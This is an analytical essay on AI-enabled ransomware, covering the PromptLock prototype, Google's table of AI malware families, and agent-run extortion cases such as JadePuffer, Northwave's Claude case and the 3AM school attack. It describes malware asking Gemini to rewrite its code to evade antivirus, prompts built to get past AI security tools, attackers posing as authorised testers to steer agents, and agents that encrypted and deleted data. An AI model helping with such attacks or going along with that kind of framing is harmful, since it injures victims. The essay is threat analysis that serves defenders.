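Raz and colleagues argued that a language model makes extortion cheaper, because it does the programmers' work, and more personal, because it can read a victim's files and tailor the threat to them. They also expected such attacks to be hard to recognise. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization*, this is because the model writes new scripts each time, which makes every attack "unique and difficult to detect".

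ESET researchers Cherepanov and Strýček made a similar case. Security Boulevard quotes them as writing that AI could automate attacks "at a speed and scale once thought impossible". They thought malware that adapts to its surroundings and changes tactics might be a new frontier.

If PromptLock was an early warning, defenders gained something from seeing the technique before criminals used it. For instance, a company could start monitoring its connections to AI services, as the NYU team recommended. This could be useful even if the prototype itself was not dangerous. But the warning assumed that criminals would adopt something similar and that existing defences would struggle against it.

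### The sceptics

Critics doubted both assumptions. In November 2025 the technology site Ars Technica looked at five malware families that Google had just described, including PromptLock, and concluded that ordinary security products could easily detect them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont told the site that progress was very slow, given that generative AI had been popular for three years.

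Experts who spoke to Assured Intelligence (2025) the same month largely agreed. Martin Kraemer of the security-training company KnowBe4 expected PromptLock to have "limited to no impact" on network defenders for the time being. Tony Gee said that a different program, PromptFlux, doesn't work. It prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite PromptFlux's code so that antivirus software won't recognise it, which he said Gemini can't do.

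The sceptics could also have pointed out that ransomware gangs already have programs that encrypt files reliably. The gangs have little reason to replace them with one that needs a connection to a model throughout the attack and sometimes gets the encryption wrong.

### Whether antivirus software can catch it

Raz said that no major antivirus product flagged the prototype when the team uploaded it, while Cherepanov said that good security software can recognise it. According to Kraemer, more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal flagged it by late November 2025.

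These statements are compatible. In August, antivirus companies had never seen the files, but after ESET published the files' identifying codes, the companies could easily recognise those exact copies.

Generating scripts at run time hides only part of PromptLock's attack. The scripts change on each run, but the program that requests them doesn't, and it stores its prompts as readable text. An antivirus company can therefore write a static signature for the program without seeing a script. An attacker could change the program too, but malware authors have been doing that for decades without AI.

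Kraemer offered the VirusTotal figure as reassurance, but it means that as many as two-thirds of the scanners still missed a program that had been in the news for three months. That is a rather poor result, though some companies may have decided not to flag an academic prototype. VirusTotal also mostly tests whether a scanner recognises a file, whereas security software on a real computer can watch what the file does. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether an attack would succeed or fail.

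Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) seems to offer a better test. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI and searched for them in records from its customers' computers. It found only 12, all of which the company's products had blocked. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how people write malware but not how it behaves when it runs, so existing defences still work.

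Unit 42's headline estimate that about 97% of AI-enabled malware exists only in research collections is probably too high. The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, so any sample written later automatically counts as one that never reached a customer. The NYU team did not start work until late July, so neither PromptLock nor anything that copied it could have appeared in those records. Yet the 405 samples probably include PromptLock, since Unit 42 mentions AI-powered ransomware with a ransom address from the first Bitcoin block, which Satoshi Nakamoto created.

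Unit 42 also doesn't describe any of the 12 programs as calling a model while running. Most were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program whose developers probably used a model to write some of the code in advance. The most widespread was a fake recipe app. The study shows that Palo Alto's products could stop these programs, but it hardly tests the NYU team's claim about run-time generation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides better evidence that AI can weaken static signatures, though by a different method. It describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products were detecting its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, and the attackers deployed the new version. Because the attackers' own agents did the rewriting, the malware on a victim's computer did not have to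 request new code from a model, so monitoring the victim's connections to AI services would probably not have revealed it.

### One Google report, two readings

The five families in the Ars Technica article came from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 5 November 2025. Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers were using AI-enabled malware in active operations, but its table of the five families gave a more mixed picture.

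| Malware | Use of AI | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| FruitShell | Carries prompts meant to get past AI security tools | Observed in operations |
| PromptFlux | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Has a model write its scripts | Experimental |
| PromptSteal | Has a model write commands for collecting documents | Observed in operations |
| QuietVault | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to search for passwords and keys | Observed in operations |

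PromptSteal is Google's name for LameHug, the Russian espionage program. Google saw three of the five programs in real operations, but one of them, FruitShell, does not use a model to carry out its attack. That leaves two programs as evidence of a "new operational phase", and both steal information. In the PromptFlux samples that Google examined, the self-rewriting function was switched off, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

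Reporters drew quite different stories from the report. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) described a major shift in cybercrime. It said attackers were deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations and named PromptFlux, PromptSteal and PromptLock, although Google had seen only PromptSteal of the three used that way. ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* presented the same findings as reassuring for now but warned that this would not last. Ars Technica's headline was too sceptical in saying that all five failed to work, since PromptSteal and QuietVault had worked well enough for attackers to use them.

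NYU Tandon took the report as confirmation that attackers were now making malware similar to its prototype. PromptSteal is similar in that a model writes its commands during the attack. But Google had identified PromptSteal in June 2025, before the NYU project began, so the prototype can't have inspired it.

Google's next update was more modest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in February 2026, reported that the main development of the previous quarter was that AI had made attackers more productive at research, deception and writing malware.

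### Criminals who direct AI agents

PromptLock ran on the victim's machine and sent a fixed series of requests to a model. Criminals can also use an AI agent, a model connected to tools that let it issue commands, read the results and decide what to do next. The attacker gives the agent a goal and directs it from outside the victim's network, often without using any new kind of malware.

A criminal was already using AI for extortion when ESET found PromptLock. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes how the criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, to extort at least 17 organisations. Claude helped break into networks, choose which data to steal, set ransom demands based on the victims' finances, and write the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data but did not encrypt it. The case supports the NYU team's prediction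 of cheap, personalised extortion, but the criminal did not need a tool like PromptLock.

The case closest to the NYU experiment came in late June 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation run by an AI agent. Sysdig calls the operator JadePuffer. The agent entered an internet-facing server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and keys, and then attacked its real target, a separate database server. It sent more than 600 pieces of code during the operation. When one login attempt failed, the agent diagnosed the problem and sent a working fix 31 seconds later.

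The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. But its code displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The agent went on to delete entire databases. According to a comment in its code, it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

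The ransom note may have been useless to the attacker as well. Its Bitcoin address appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. The address belongs to a working wallet, but Sysdig could not tell whether the operator controlled it. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought the missing key and the address suggested that the operator was unskilled (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*).

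The NYU prototype had much the same faults. Its payment address was a placeholder, and its smaller model often got the encryption wrong. This sort of unreliability made the attack worse for JadePuffer's victim, because there was no decryption key to buy, though sceptics tend to treat it as a reason for calm.

Clark overstated the language model's role when he described the operation as "driven end-to-end" by it. He told CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers behind the attack and pointed the agent at its target. The agent logged in to the database server with administrator credentials that Sysdig never saw it collect. CyberScoop took this to mean that a person had obtained them in an earlier break-in. Obtaining them would have been one of the harder parts of the attack.

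A few days later, the incident-response company Northwave described a similar case with more direct evidence in *How AI Is Changing the Ransomware Kill Chain* (2026). Investigators gained access to a system the attacker had used and found reports, apparently written by Claude, listing the steps a Claude agent had carried out. They also found more than 50 scripts, all created within a few hours and many containing the victim's machine names and passwords. The attacker had presented the job as an authorised security test, much as the NYU team had worded its prompts to look like legitimate tasks.

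Northwave says the AI carried out 95% of the attack, but it doesn't explain how it measured this. The agent's reports do not cover the final deployment of the ransomware. Northwave suggests that either the model refused to do this step or the attacker preferred to do it by hand.

It is less clear how a person and a model divided the work in an attack on a group of British schools in September 2026. Baciu, of the security company Bitdefender, attributes the attack in *3AM Hits European Schools* to an affiliate of 3AM, a gang that supplies ransomware to other criminals. Baciu thinks a person chose the tasks and a model dealt with the errors. New tasks came minutes apart. After a failed command, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, and a complete rewrite took no longer than a small change. A person would normally need more time for the rewrite.

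This is reasonable evidence that a model wrote the commands, but it doesn't show that an agent was running them. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, and Baciu acknowledges that a person could have been copying text between a model and the victim's network. The ransomware was conventional. The attackers reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*). Bitdefender expects such human-AI attacks to become more common in 2027.

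Extortion without encryption has changed in the same way. A report by Anthropic describes several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to leak it. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in the report, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic selected these cases because they were unusual, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

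All of this supports the general warning that models could take over much of the work of extortion, but not the more specific idea that ransomware would carry its own prompts and call a model from the victim's machine. Malware that calls a model has reached real victims, but the known examples are mainly tools for spying and theft.

### No known use of PromptLock's design

By late 2026 there was no public report of criminals using PromptLock's files or a program built to the same design. ZeroFox, another security company, had not seen anyone selling ready-made kits for agent-run attacks in the first half of the year either. The company considered agent-written code unreliable and likely to lead to failed extortion demands. The lack of reports is only moderate evidence that nobody tried, because investigators might never see a failed attack, and a successful one might leave behind only the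 scripts.

Criminals probably have good reasons to prefer agents. An attacker who directs a model from outside can change the plan halfway through and doesn't have to leave the prompts in a file for investigators to read. PromptLock's approach might suit someone who wanted to attack thousands of machines without supervising each one, but nobody is known to have done so.

The NYU experiment was still relevant to what came later, because JadePuffer's agent used the same cycle of running code and correcting errors as the prototype. There is no sign that JadePuffer's operator got the idea from NYU. Coding assistants already worked this way, and the Claude Code extortionist was using one before the public had heard of PromptLock.

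### Who checked the evidence

Most of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in how the threat is perceived. Sysdig, Bitdefender and Northwave sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to emphasise what is new. Reassuring findings can also help sales. Unit 42, which found that existing defences work, is part of Palo Alto, which sells such defences. Anthropic is in a more awkward position because it is reporting crimes committed with its own product, although its reports also advertise its ability to catch them.

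LameHug has the best independent support, because Google and Ukraine's computer emergency response team both linked its use to APT28. Only Anthropic had the full record of what the criminal in the Claude Code extortion case asked the model to do.

Sysdig's claim to have documented the first agent-run ransomware has had no comparable check. Clark's report mentions planted text and a "jail", which suggests that the first server was a decoy set up to record attackers. This would explain why Sysdig could see so much and other companies could not. Sysdig published addresses and other traces that others could look for, but Expel's commentary and an analysis by the security company Brandefense both relied on Sysdig's account. By mid-July, Assured Intelligence (2026) was attributing the claim of a "first" to "experts", which made it sound more widely established than it was.

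Northwave's case makes Sysdig's account more believable, because investigators at a different company found an agent doing similar work. It also makes the claim of a "first" harder to accept. Northwave published five days after Sysdig but did not say when the attack it investigated happened, so that attack may have come earlier. Bitdefender was more careful, calling the 3AM attack only the first of its kind that it had investigated.
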